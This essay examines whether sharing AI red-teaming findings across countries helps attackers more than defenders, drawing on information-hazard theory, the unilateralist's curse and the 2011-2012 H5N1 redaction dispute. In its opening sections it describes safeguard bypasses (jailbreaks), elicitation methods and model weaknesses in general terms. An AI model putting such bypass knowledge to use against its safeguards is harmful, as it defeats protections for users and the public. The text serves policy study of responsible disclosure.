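# When sharing red-teaming findings across borders helps attackers more than defenders

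## What red-teaming findings contain and whom they help

Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, so that its makers can fix the faults. Armies use a "red" team to play the enemy in exercises, software companies pay people to break into their own networks, and AI developers now do something similar with language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes red-teaming at Anthropic, an AI company, as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating it to avoid them.

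Red-teaming findings describe how a model fails. The model's developer can use them to fix the fault, and a rival developer can check its own model for the same one. An attacker can use them to do the harm that the testers only simulated. Biologists use the term dual-use research for work whose results can serve both protection and harm, and they have argued over when to publish it since 2001, when an Australian team reported an experiment on a mouse virus related to smallpox.

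Sharing findings with testers abroad leads to more and better testing, because they may know languages, threats and methods that the home team does not. But each new recipient might leak the findings, and no single authority can hold recipients in several countries to one rule.

### Basic terms

A school might let its pupils use an AI model as a homework tutor, on condition that it explains things and never writes their essays. Teachers who try to make it write an essay are red-teaming it.

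A misuse evaluation measures how much a model could help someone do serious harm, for example with a biological weapon. The school's harmless equivalent would be to give the tutor fifty essay titles and count the finished essays. A low count could mean that the tutor cannot write essays, or only that the teachers did not try very hard to get it to. Testers therefore put a lot of work into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability with methods such as added tools, extra training or careful instructions. For the tutor, this might mean connecting it to the library catalogue before the test starts.

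A safeguard bypass, often called a jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. If teachers testing a school's AI tutor find a way of asking that reliably gets it to write an essay it should refuse to write, they have found a bypass. Uplift is the help a person gets from a model beyond what they could get without it. To measure it, the school could let one class use the tutor, give another only the library and a search engine, and compare their marks.

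Coverage is the share of models, languages, threats and kinds of attack that some defender has tested. A school that tested its AI tutor only on history essays in English doesn't know how it handles chemistry homework in Welsh. Real tests have similar gaps. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 testers, all based in the United States, and about 50 testers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. The models, now long obsolete, had learned partly from computer code, yet no attack in the collection asked for harmful code. In their own informal testing, the researchers also found successful kinds of attack that no hired tester had tried. More attacks from the same testers would probably not have closed these gaps. Testing across languages is still a young practice. The *Publications* page of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists a July 2026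 brief on multilingual evaluations whose title describes the practices as "emerging".

### Five layers of a finding

A red-teaming finding has at least five layers, and a tester can share some of them and withhold the rest.

| Layer | What it contains | In the case of the homework tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | The conclusion, often a score or a level of risk | The tutor wrote 12 of 50 essays |
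| Test design | Who tested, for how long, against what comparison, and how they scored the answers | Ten teachers, two hours each, two markers per essay |
| Test questions | The tasks themselves and the answers that count as correct | The fifty titles and the marking scheme |
| Elicitation method | The tools, training or instructions that brought out the model's ability | Library access and practice on old essays |
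| Specific weakness | The fault, together with the model it affects | One type of request that the current version fails to refuse |

Items lower in the table are not always more dangerous to share. The questions and answer key of a biological test can be hazardous even if the model gets every question wrong, because the answer key itself contains expert knowledge. A headline finding can be harmless to share about one model and unwise to share about another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends naming the models tested, but warns against drawing attention to one that is both good at producing harmful information and poorly safeguarded.

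The experts behind that brief could not agree on the elicitation layer. Many of them wanted developers to publish their methods, since a reader who does not know how hard the testers pushed cannot interpret a low score, but an attacker can learn how to push from the same description. The specific weakness has the most immediate value to both sides, because an attacker can exploit it the same day and the developer cannot fix it without knowing what it is.

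### Information hazards and attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives the standard definition of an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm directly or enable someone to cause it. The paper distinguishes specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, from general ideas, which a well-prepared developer can turn into a working device without the details. Even a demonstration that something is possible can help, because the next team then knows that its effort will not be wasted.

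An attention hazard is a risk that arises when publicity points attackers to a promising idea, even one that is already public. Bostrom explains that an adversary has countless possible ways to do harm and must search widely for the effective ones. A defender who announces which weakness worries them most does part of that search for the adversary. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites accounts in which American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. The headline result of a red-teaming exercise can therefore do harm even when it is published without the rest of the findings.

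Secrecy can also help attackers. Bostrom pointed out that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable, and Lewis and colleagues add that a loud public quarrel over whether to release something also draws attention to it. Anyone who wants to withhold a finding does better to decide early and quietly.

There are three common ways to hold back part of a finding:

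- Redaction means publishing a finding with its hazardous details removed. In a worked example from RAND's Meselson Center, a research group on biological threats, a study of intermediate risk goes ahead and its results appear without the methods or the sensitive data; the example comes from *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). A US advisory board had wanted something similar for two papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011.
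- Tiered access means giving different groups different amounts of detail after checking who they are. The check does not bind what a recipient does next: one of RAND's experts observed that it is very difficult to control information further once a government has it, even on a "need-to-know" basis.
- Delayed release means holding a finding back until a repair is ready or a set time has passed, which is common practice with software flaws.

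### When publication favours attack or defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give a framework for judging whether a publication will prevent more misuse than it causes. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI at first held back in 2019. Critics of that decision borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build the tool anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy does not work. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments depend on facts about software, so anyone applying them to another field has to check whether those facts hold there.

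A publication adds little to the danger if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by rediscovering it independently or sharing it among themselves. It also adds little if they cannot use the work, because they never come across it, do not understand it, or lack the necessary money, equipment or skills. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since knowing how a detector is designed helps people evade it.

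The attackers who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone differs between parts of one publication. A deep insight helps skilled groups who had narrowly missed it, while ready-made code helps people who could not have written it. The same is true of the layers of a red-teaming finding. A written-out safeguard bypass helps a wide range of attackers, because using it takes no skill beyond typing. An elicitation method that involves retraining a model helps only groups with engineers and computing power, and some of those would have worked it out themselves.

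How much the need for skill protects against misuse is disputed. *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* (DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall), written after a team rebuilt an extinct relative of smallpox from synthetic DNA, argues that such work would stay technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker. That argument depends on the skills people have now. A language model that explains a specialist paper to a layman and answers questions when the work goes wrong could lower the skill required, so that sharing more kinds of findings would help attackers more than defenders. Uplift studies are designed to measure how much models lower that requirement.

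Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have found the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and how many more people will work on a solution once the knowledge is public. They also ask whether an effective defence exists and how easily it spreads, the two conditions that most distinguish one field from another. The repair itself has to spread, because knowing about a fault doesn't protect anyone whose system still has it.

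A programmer can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates carry it to users. Door locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks by hand, building by building. The blueprint of a uranium centrifuge is even less useful to defenders, because it does not help anyone build a better bunker.

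Shevlane and Dafoe placed much AI research closer to locks than to software, whose flaws are easier to patch. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no one can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They noted that this calculation left out the other benefits of open science.

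Their conclusion concerns research that creates a new ability, such as writing convincing fake news, and does not carry over directly to red-teaming. A red-teaming finding usually concerns a fault in a particular model. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can change it for every user at once, and in that respect it resembles software. The comparison fails for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair or withdraw existing copies. It may also fail for hosted models, because blocking one way of asking is a superficial change, and if the weakness lies in how the model learned, a slightly different request may still work. Other developers may have built the same fault into their own models, and they will not fix it until somebody tells them.

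Anthropic faced this choice in 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues decided to publish their whole collection of attacks. At each turn of a conversation, testers saw two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one. The company used these pairs to train a scoring program, which it then used to make its models safer. Outside researchers could do the same with the published data, and few could afford to collect their own, because the hired testers alone had cost at least $60,000 and engineering and computing raised the bill at least tenfold. But the same pairs could also be used to train a more harmful model, and the attacks might reveal unknown weaknesses in systems already in use. The team consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, most of whom favoured release, and published the collection. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms the decision looks sound, since defenders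 had much to gain and many of the attacks drew out little worse than insults and hate speech. Publishing a collection of expert biological questions would be harder to defend. Ganguli and colleagues regretted deciding "in a vacuum" and wished for a neutral forum.

### Few skilled attackers or many unskilled ones

The usual argument for openness is that attackers will rediscover the findings anyway, but Lewis and colleagues showed that its strength depends on which attackers one expects. If the threat is a handful of highly capable groups, such as state weapons programmes, they probably know the easy findings already, so publishing those findings does little harm and helps every defender who had missed them. But if the threat is a large number of people with little skill, publishing even an easy finding gives it to all of them at once, when many would never have discovered it alone.

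Whether it makes sense to keep a safeguard bypass secret depends on the attacker. If an expert might find the bypass in an afternoon, secrecy is pointless against an intelligence service but still quite useful against ten thousand amateurs. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly warn against looking only at the most capable attackers. A red team that justifies publication by saying "any competent adversary would know this" has not considered less skilled attackers.

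Lewis and colleagues propose, as general principles, that researchers predict which work is likely to produce hazardous information before they begin it, spell out how and how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad actors. When an attack needs several pieces of knowledge, they consider the hardest one to discover the most dangerous to publish. They also consider information more hazardous when it substitutes for something the attacker lacks, such as money or practical skill. They note that the danger can grow after publication as equipment gets cheaper, and that uncertainty about its size is usually a reason for caution.

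The two frameworks differ on how to treat a result that adds little to what is already public. Lewis and colleagues measure a hazard by what it adds to widely available information. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that attackers may rediscover a result, but they don't want researchers to excuse publishing it because another team will soon do the same or because earlier papers already contain most of it. If every team reasons that its own contribution is small, the field ends up publishing everything. They want researchers to ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. Lewis and colleagues' measure suits a single laboratory with a single result, but the question about the whole field seems better for an agreement among several national testing bodies, because the agreement will decide hundreds of cases.

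### The unilateralist's curse

Several groups often hold the same finding, and any one of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this leads to too many releases even if everyone means well. Each group estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too optimistic. The finding comes out as soon as the most optimistic group thinks it should, even if the average estimate is that publication would do more harm than good.

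The arithmetic is short. If publication would in fact be harmful, and each of N holders has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues take a case in which the true value of the act is −1 and the holders' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder then makes a harmful release about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one holder does so is about one half with four holders and 97 per cent with twenty. Real evaluators read the same papers and talk to one another, so their errors are not independent and the true chance should rise more slowly, but it still rises with the number of holders.

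Biosecurity writers' usual example is the synthesis of horsepox virus. The American company Tonix paid for the work, and a Canadian team carried it out. *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the reported cost as $100,000. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was an instance of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred pursues research that the rest would have left alone. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), the lead scientist discussed the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, a company press release followed in March 2017, and *Science* brought the story to a wide audience that July. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

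Journals reject papers for many reasons, so the rejections do not prove that those two editors were careful and the one who accepted the paper was careless. The timing matters more, because the idea had been in the news for months before any journal printed the methods, and by then an editor could no longer prevent the attention hazard. Publication then made the hazard worse. According to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), it led to media coverage that spelled out the implications.

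Within one country, a law or an agency can settle who decides whether to share a finding, but there is often no such authority between countries. Bostrom and colleagues note that obeying national law only moves the unilateralist's curse to the level of countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an act is the most likely to allow it. Consultation could address this, but the holders of a finding may not know who the others are. They also share the finding when they describe it to a foreign partner to ask whether they should share it.

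Without consulting the others, a holder can demand stronger evidence before acting, because their own estimate decides the outcome only when everyone else's is lower. In one version of the model, a holder should go ahead only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 when there are two holders, and 1 when there are four. Holders who can talk to each other can vote, or pause together as American microbiologists did in 1974, when they stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments until a conference had agreed on guidelines.

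*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents are not inherently subject to the unilateralist's curse, because people who know they are fallible will act more conservatively. Bostrom and colleagues agree that this is true of ideally rational agents but doubt that humans come close to that ideal. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises a harder objection from history, using the original paper's concession that much recognised progress began with dissidents and whistleblowers whom a majority would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that they benefited from encouraging it. Neither reply shows how strongly people who test AI models are discouraged from acting independently today. Ganguli and colleagues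 thought that most organisations that red-team their systems have strong incentives against sharing what they find. If so, some of them are probably publishing too little.

International work also produces the unilateralist's curse in reverse. When every partner must consent to an action, a single partner that overestimates the danger can stop it. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Countries that exchange red-teaming findings can suffer both errors at once if one recipient releases a detail that the others would have withheld and another blocks a test that the others need.

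## The H5N1 papers of 2011–2012: redaction tried and abandoned

In November 2011 a US advisory board asked two research teams to publish their bird flu findings without the methods and data. The board had never made such a request. It reversed its advice four months later, largely because nobody had found a way to get the missing details to the foreign laboratories that needed them.

### The experiments and the first recommendation

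H5N1 is a type of influenza that mainly infects birds. It rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of those with a confirmed infection had died. It did not pass easily from person to person, and some respected virologists thought it never would. *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a May 2012 Scientific American article that first appeared in *Nature*, reports that a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2006 made finding out whether it could a research priority. The NIH then funded several projects to answer this question, including one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Each team produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for humans.

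The 2006 panel had looked closely at laboratory safety, but one member recalled that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". The panel could have raised them, since a 2004 report to the US government had listed seven types of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, and the H5N1 work fell under at least two.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and Doherty and Thomas recalled in *Dangerous for ferrets* (2012) that it was widely discussed there. He then submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*. Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that the US government had set up after the anthrax letters of 2001. The board, which can only advise, had reviewed two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and recommended full publication.

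On 12 October 2011, couriers began delivering the H5N1 manuscripts to eight board members, who were told to destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined them, and over five and a half weeks the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, first thought redaction was a slippery slope, but he changed his mind when he saw how easily someone could repeat the work.

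On 21 November the board recommended redaction, which meant releasing one layer of the finding, the headline result, and withholding another, the method. Later accounts disagree about this, and Lewis and colleagues write that the board recommended against publishing the papers. In its own text, which the science writer Carl Zimmer reproduced in full (Zimmer, *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*), the board first advised that neither manuscript should appear with complete data and experimental details. It then advised that the conclusions should appear, without the details that would let someone replicate the experiments. Anyone who read only the first point could take it for a refusal. The NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) describes the advice in the same way as the second point. So does an explanation that the members published in January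 2012, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), in which they say they were unanimous and wanted the basic result communicated "without methods or details".

The US health department accepted the advice and passed it to the researchers and the journals, who were free to ignore it. The editors of *Science* replied that their decision would depend heavily on a written plan for giving the omitted information to every responsible scientist who asked for it. The government said it was working on one.

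Some virologists objected to redaction even with such a plan. Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University told Zimmer that the point of a scientific paper is to let others reproduce the work, and that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who become interested in a problem. A list of approved recipients would leave those scientists out, because nobody could vouch for them before they entered the field.

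### The moratorium and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on work that makes highly pathogenic bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and on any experiment with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. The NIH and other US agencies said they would observe it too. According to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), 36 researchers were behind the announcement, and they extended the moratorium, which was still in place that November.

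The moratorium applied to new experiments and did not settle who could read the results of the old ones, although the journals separately agreed to hold the papers back. The board had also discussed pausing the broad communication of such results, and had compared the moment to the recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s.

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February to discuss access to the papers. It invited 22 people, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both the full and the redacted versions under tight security. They agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently public health officials needed the information, and that full disclosure was preferable from a public health perspective. Before publication, they wanted a plan for explaining the studies to the public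 and a review of laboratory safety and security.

Most of the attendees were academic influenza researchers, whose field stood to gain from publication. The WHO had also asked them only to find practical solutions for access and storage, leaving the wider debate for later. Their preference for disclosure therefore carries less weight than the practical problems they raised with redaction, which the US government also encountered.

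### The board's reversal

The NIH asked the board to reconsider, and it met on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members had two hours to read the revised manuscripts. They then questioned the researchers and heard a classified security briefing, along with new information about how the virus was evolving in nature. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

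The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because neither virus appeared to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought that the data might help health officials monitor wild viruses, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation. Their one condition was that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would enable someone to build a virus with both properties.

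The six dissenters saw the same data but thought that Fouchier's altered virus looked as pathogenic as the natural strain it came from, and that his paper would directly enable misuse. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains.

Since November, Fouchier had made clear that his virus was less deadly than some members had supposed, and the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. But David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publication, said he saw no new data that made the virus look less dangerous. The board's options had also changed. Officials told the members that no system for controlled access existed and that one would be very hard to set up, so they had to choose between publishing Fouchier's paper in full and not publishing it at all. Paul Keim, the acting chair, and several others still said afterwards that they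 would have preferred publication with controlled access to some of the data. The 12–6 vote is weak evidence that full publication was better than redaction, because redaction was no longer one of the choices.

Michael Osterholm, another board member, complained in a leaked letter that the presentations had been one-sided and designed to favour publication. The board's director at the NIH disagreed. The NIH managed the board and had funded both the experiments and some of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, who voted to publish both papers, admitted that the thought of biting the hand that fed him had crossed his mind, though he said he had followed his conscience. This does not show that the vote was wrong, but a body that judges whether to release a finding is easier to trust if it does not depend on the organisation that paid for the work.

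*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why nobody could share the withheld details

The board first planned for the journals to print the conclusions and for a separate channel to carry the full text to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for it. The journals could easily have done their part, but nobody managed to build the channel.

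The participants in Geneva listed what restricting access to the details would require. Someone had to set criteria for access and choose an organisation to apply them. The details then had to reach laboratories in many countries securely and stay confidential there. According to the WHO's report, the practical problems could not be solved in the time available, although a similar mechanism might be worth building for future cases.

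Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods and knowledge abroad, so a laboratory might need a licence before it could email the full paper to a colleague in Vietnam. Freedom-of-information laws let people request documents from public bodies. A state laboratory that received the full paper in confidence might later have had to give it to anyone who asked.

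Withholding the details also threatened relations with the countries in Asia where H5N1 was circulating, because researchers elsewhere depended on them for samples. After Indonesia refused to share its samples, the WHO's members negotiated for years and in 2011 agreed on rules for exchanging influenza viruses and the benefits of research on them. To officials in countries like Indonesia, redaction looked like an attempt to keep those benefits from them.

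*Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) points to a similar problem under the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty forbids states to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but it also requires them to exchange knowledge as fully as possible for peaceful purposes. If a government hides the methods of an experiment because it considers them useful for weapons, other governments may suspect it of running a secret weapons programme.

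After the Malta talk in September 2011, anyone interested in H5N1 knew that the virus could become airborne between mammals, so redaction could no longer prevent the attention hazard. The board's unprecedented request drew still more attention to the papers. But redaction could still have protected most of the details. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the Dutch biosecurity expert Koos van der Bruggen recalled in an interview that Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details after Malta.

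Some participants in Geneva argued that redaction would have been pointless, since the methods were not new and knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. This is true of experts, but David Franz, a member of the US board, said he did not want to give information to "amateurs – or terrorists". Enemark notes that a published paper saves readers the time and skill needed to gather and combine scattered information, so redaction could have offered some protection against amateurs, at least for a while. It was unworkable because there was no arrangement for the readers who needed the full text.

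In its November 2012 report, the NSABB described the kind of H5N1 research that might still justify restricted communication. It named four attributes:

- The work produces a strain that spreads more easily or is otherwise more dangerous, and that could cause substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
- A person could misuse the results with little further information and with skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

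A finding might not need all four, and the board accepted that applying them depends on informed but subjective judgement. It also suggested that a delay could make sense until countermeasures were widely available. It left the design of an access system to others. An AI testing body that wants to leave an elicitation method out of its public reports would have to design such a system first, before it has a dangerous result, by deciding which foreign partners may see the method and under what law it can send them the details.

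### The Dutch export licence

While the US board was reconsidering its advice, the Dutch government separately used export rules to control Fouchier's paper. In March 2012 the health minister said Fouchier would need an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, a news report from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota.

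The legal basis was a 2009 EU regulation on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Under the regulation, "technology" includes technical information, and "export" includes sending it by email. The list of controlled items included highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses. Because *Science* is an American journal, the government considered submitting the final manuscript to be an export of controlled technology by Fouchier. No European government had ever applied the regulation to a scientific paper. The maximum penalty was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

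Fouchier at first said that he did not need a permit. On 23 April the government held a closed meeting in The Hague with thirty experts. The Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a letter to the Dutch parliament, lists representatives of both journals, the WHO, the European Commission and six countries, including Indonesia and Vietnam. The meeting had no mandate to reach conclusions. Fouchier then applied for the permit, which the government could have refused, and the responsible minister, Henk Bleker, granted it on 27 April. In his own short letter to parliament, also titled *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker (2012) cited only the US board's advice and the American government's decision to follow it.

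The Erasmus Medical Center received the permit but objected to the requirement to have one. The government rejected the objection, and the dispute went to court. The regulation exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Fouchier's lawyer argued that both exemptions applied, because other scientists had already described the methods and the team only wanted to understand how the virus spreads.

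On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that the study went beyond known methods, and it took *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as a sign that the findings were new. It also found that the work was not basic research, because making an airborne virus was a practical goal. The court held that individual researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, because states could not then meet their obligation under a United Nations resolution to prevent the spread of biological weapons. The reasoning about novelty is awkward for researchers, since journals generally want new results, which would seldom already be in the public domain.

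The appeal court in Amsterdam threw out this ruling in 2015 without deciding whether it was right. (Enemark dates the decision to 18 June and Arms Control Law to 15 July.) The judges reasoned that Fouchier had suffered no damage because he had asked for a permit and got it, so there was no case to hear. So nobody knows whether Dutch researchers need a permit to publish work of this kind. Van der Bruggen said that most people assumed the requirement still stood, and that a researcher who wanted to challenge it should go to court before applying for a permit.

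He also pointed out that export law fits badly with the way scientists communicate. A paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no permit, yet people around the world could read it within minutes. Neither court explained how to treat online publication, and the rule, if applied strictly, could require a permit for a conference talk or an email. In 2026 an export order on AI models raised a similar problem for people who test them.

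Voluntary rules had not settled the matter either. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, adopted in 2007, and believed his experiments complied with it. Van der Bruggen, who helped evaluate the code, said it was meant to make scientists think about misuse and could not be used to decide whether a particular experiment was acceptable. He and his colleagues at the Dutch academy of sciences proposed a permanent commission that researchers could consult during a project. The government rejected the proposal in 2014, saying its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

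Enemark mainly criticizes the regulation for giving the government only two choices, to allow full publication or to forbid it. He proposes a third, a permit for "targeted export". The researcher would name individual recipients, and the government would approve the list, pay for the transfer, and then report the findings to the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. This would have removed one of the legal obstacles that Collins described, at least on the European side. It would not have stopped a recipient from passing the paper on, and scientists would have had less reason to cooperate, because a restricted paper helps a career less than one in *Science*.

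### Surveillance, misuse and accidents

The main argument for publication was that it would help health officials recognise a dangerous virus in time. In remarks quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Fouchier said that if laboratories found the same genetic changes in wild birds or poultry, the affected countries should act very aggressively to stamp out the outbreak. If that failed, he said, they would have had more time to test vaccines and antiviral drugs. This argument depends on the findings reaching the people who collect samples from poultry, who work in the countries where the virus circulates. A warning sign known only to a few American and European laboratories would not help them.

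The dissenters on the board doubted that the benefit would arrive soon. Wild viruses might evolve along a different path from the one in the laboratory, and officials who concentrated on the published changes might miss more important ones. The dissenters also thought surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. Keim agreed about surveillance and added that the available vaccines and drugs were not good enough to stop a pandemic even with early warning. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders can use the knowledge, and a country that cannot test enough birds or act on the results would gain little from a warning.

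Those worried about misuse argued that the papers could serve as a recipe. Fouchier replied that terrorists had many easier methods and would not choose this one. Enemark cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied weapons programmes and found that an organisation's structure and management strongly affect whether it can use the knowledge it acquires. Both points suggest that few attackers could have followed the recipe in 2012. They apply less to later years, when the necessary skills may be easier to obtain.

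Accidents received less attention at first. The board's January 2012 explanation deals almost entirely with deliberate misuse. But publication could also lead honest scientists to repeat the experiments in less careful laboratories. Enemark reports a calculation by Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, who estimated that the chance of a scientist somewhere becoming infected by accident approaches 20 per cent over ten years. Fouchier answered that research had never triggered a pandemic, though researchers have accidentally caught dangerous viruses such as SARS without anyone noticing at first. The risk of accidents is also an argument against controlled access, because the laboratories that would qualify to receive the details are the ones able to repeat the work. Most red-teaming findings differ in this respect, because repeating a safeguard bypass on an isolated copy of a model does not risk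 starting an epidemic.

The evidence since 2012 does not settle whether the surveillance argument was right. No study appears to have measured whether the two papers helped anyone detect a dangerous strain earlier or changed how a country responded to an outbreak. Lewis and colleagues judged in 2018 that the arguments for and against publication remained largely unresolved. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, published in 2025 after the virus had spread to cattle, argues that scientists cannot understand the pandemic risk without examining viruses that could easily evolve from those in circulation, and that strict oversight and public hostility to virology are holding such work back. This supports the case for doing similar research, but it doesn't show that the 2012 papers improved surveillance, or that surveillance teams needed every detail in them. The absence of an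 attack so far would not show that publication was safe, either.

### US rules in 2026

After 2012 the US government put most of its effort into deciding which experiments to fund, so that fewer dangerous manuscripts would reach journals. On the first day of the board's March 2012 meeting, the government released a policy requiring agencies to identify and monitor dual-use research of concern among the projects they funded. In October 2014 it paused funding for some experiments that make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous (NSABB minutes, 2016). Further policies followed in 2014, 2017 and 2024.

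President Trump's executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement within 120 days, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, came about ten months late and replaces all the earlier policies. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research.

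| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or a change in the hosts an agent can infect, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function: work that could potentially lead to one of those outcomes and to serious harm | Permitted if an independent review body recommends it and confirms that it does not fall in the row above |
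| Work in a "country of concern", or abroad by an institution or person "of concern" | Prohibited |
| Other work that could pose a threat, in a country whose oversight falls short of US standards | Permitted only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to provide oversight |

Both H5N1 projects set out to discover whether the virus could spread between mammals, so the NIH almost certainly could not fund them today. Researchers who unexpectedly find that their work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The ban does not cover research at institutions that receive no federal money, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to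 stop dangerous gain-of-function work nationwide.

The policy's definition of serious consequences for society can include an information hazard, meaning harm from information itself, but its rules on publication are light. A funding agency can make a grant conditional on limits to information sharing or on early disclosure to a journal. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous work, and authors describe their precautions if a journal asks. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The policy does not create a channel for sending restricted results to foreign laboratories, although the board had called such a channel a critical need in 2012.

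Purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, remains legal to fund unless it involves a person, institution or country of concern. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not call for a ban on AI in hazardous biological projects. The White House science office will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor the combination of AI and biology.

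Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their detailed guidance. Until they do and the new review system is running, the 2025 order still suspends federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work.

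## Mousepox and botulinum toxin H: full publication and a withheld sequence

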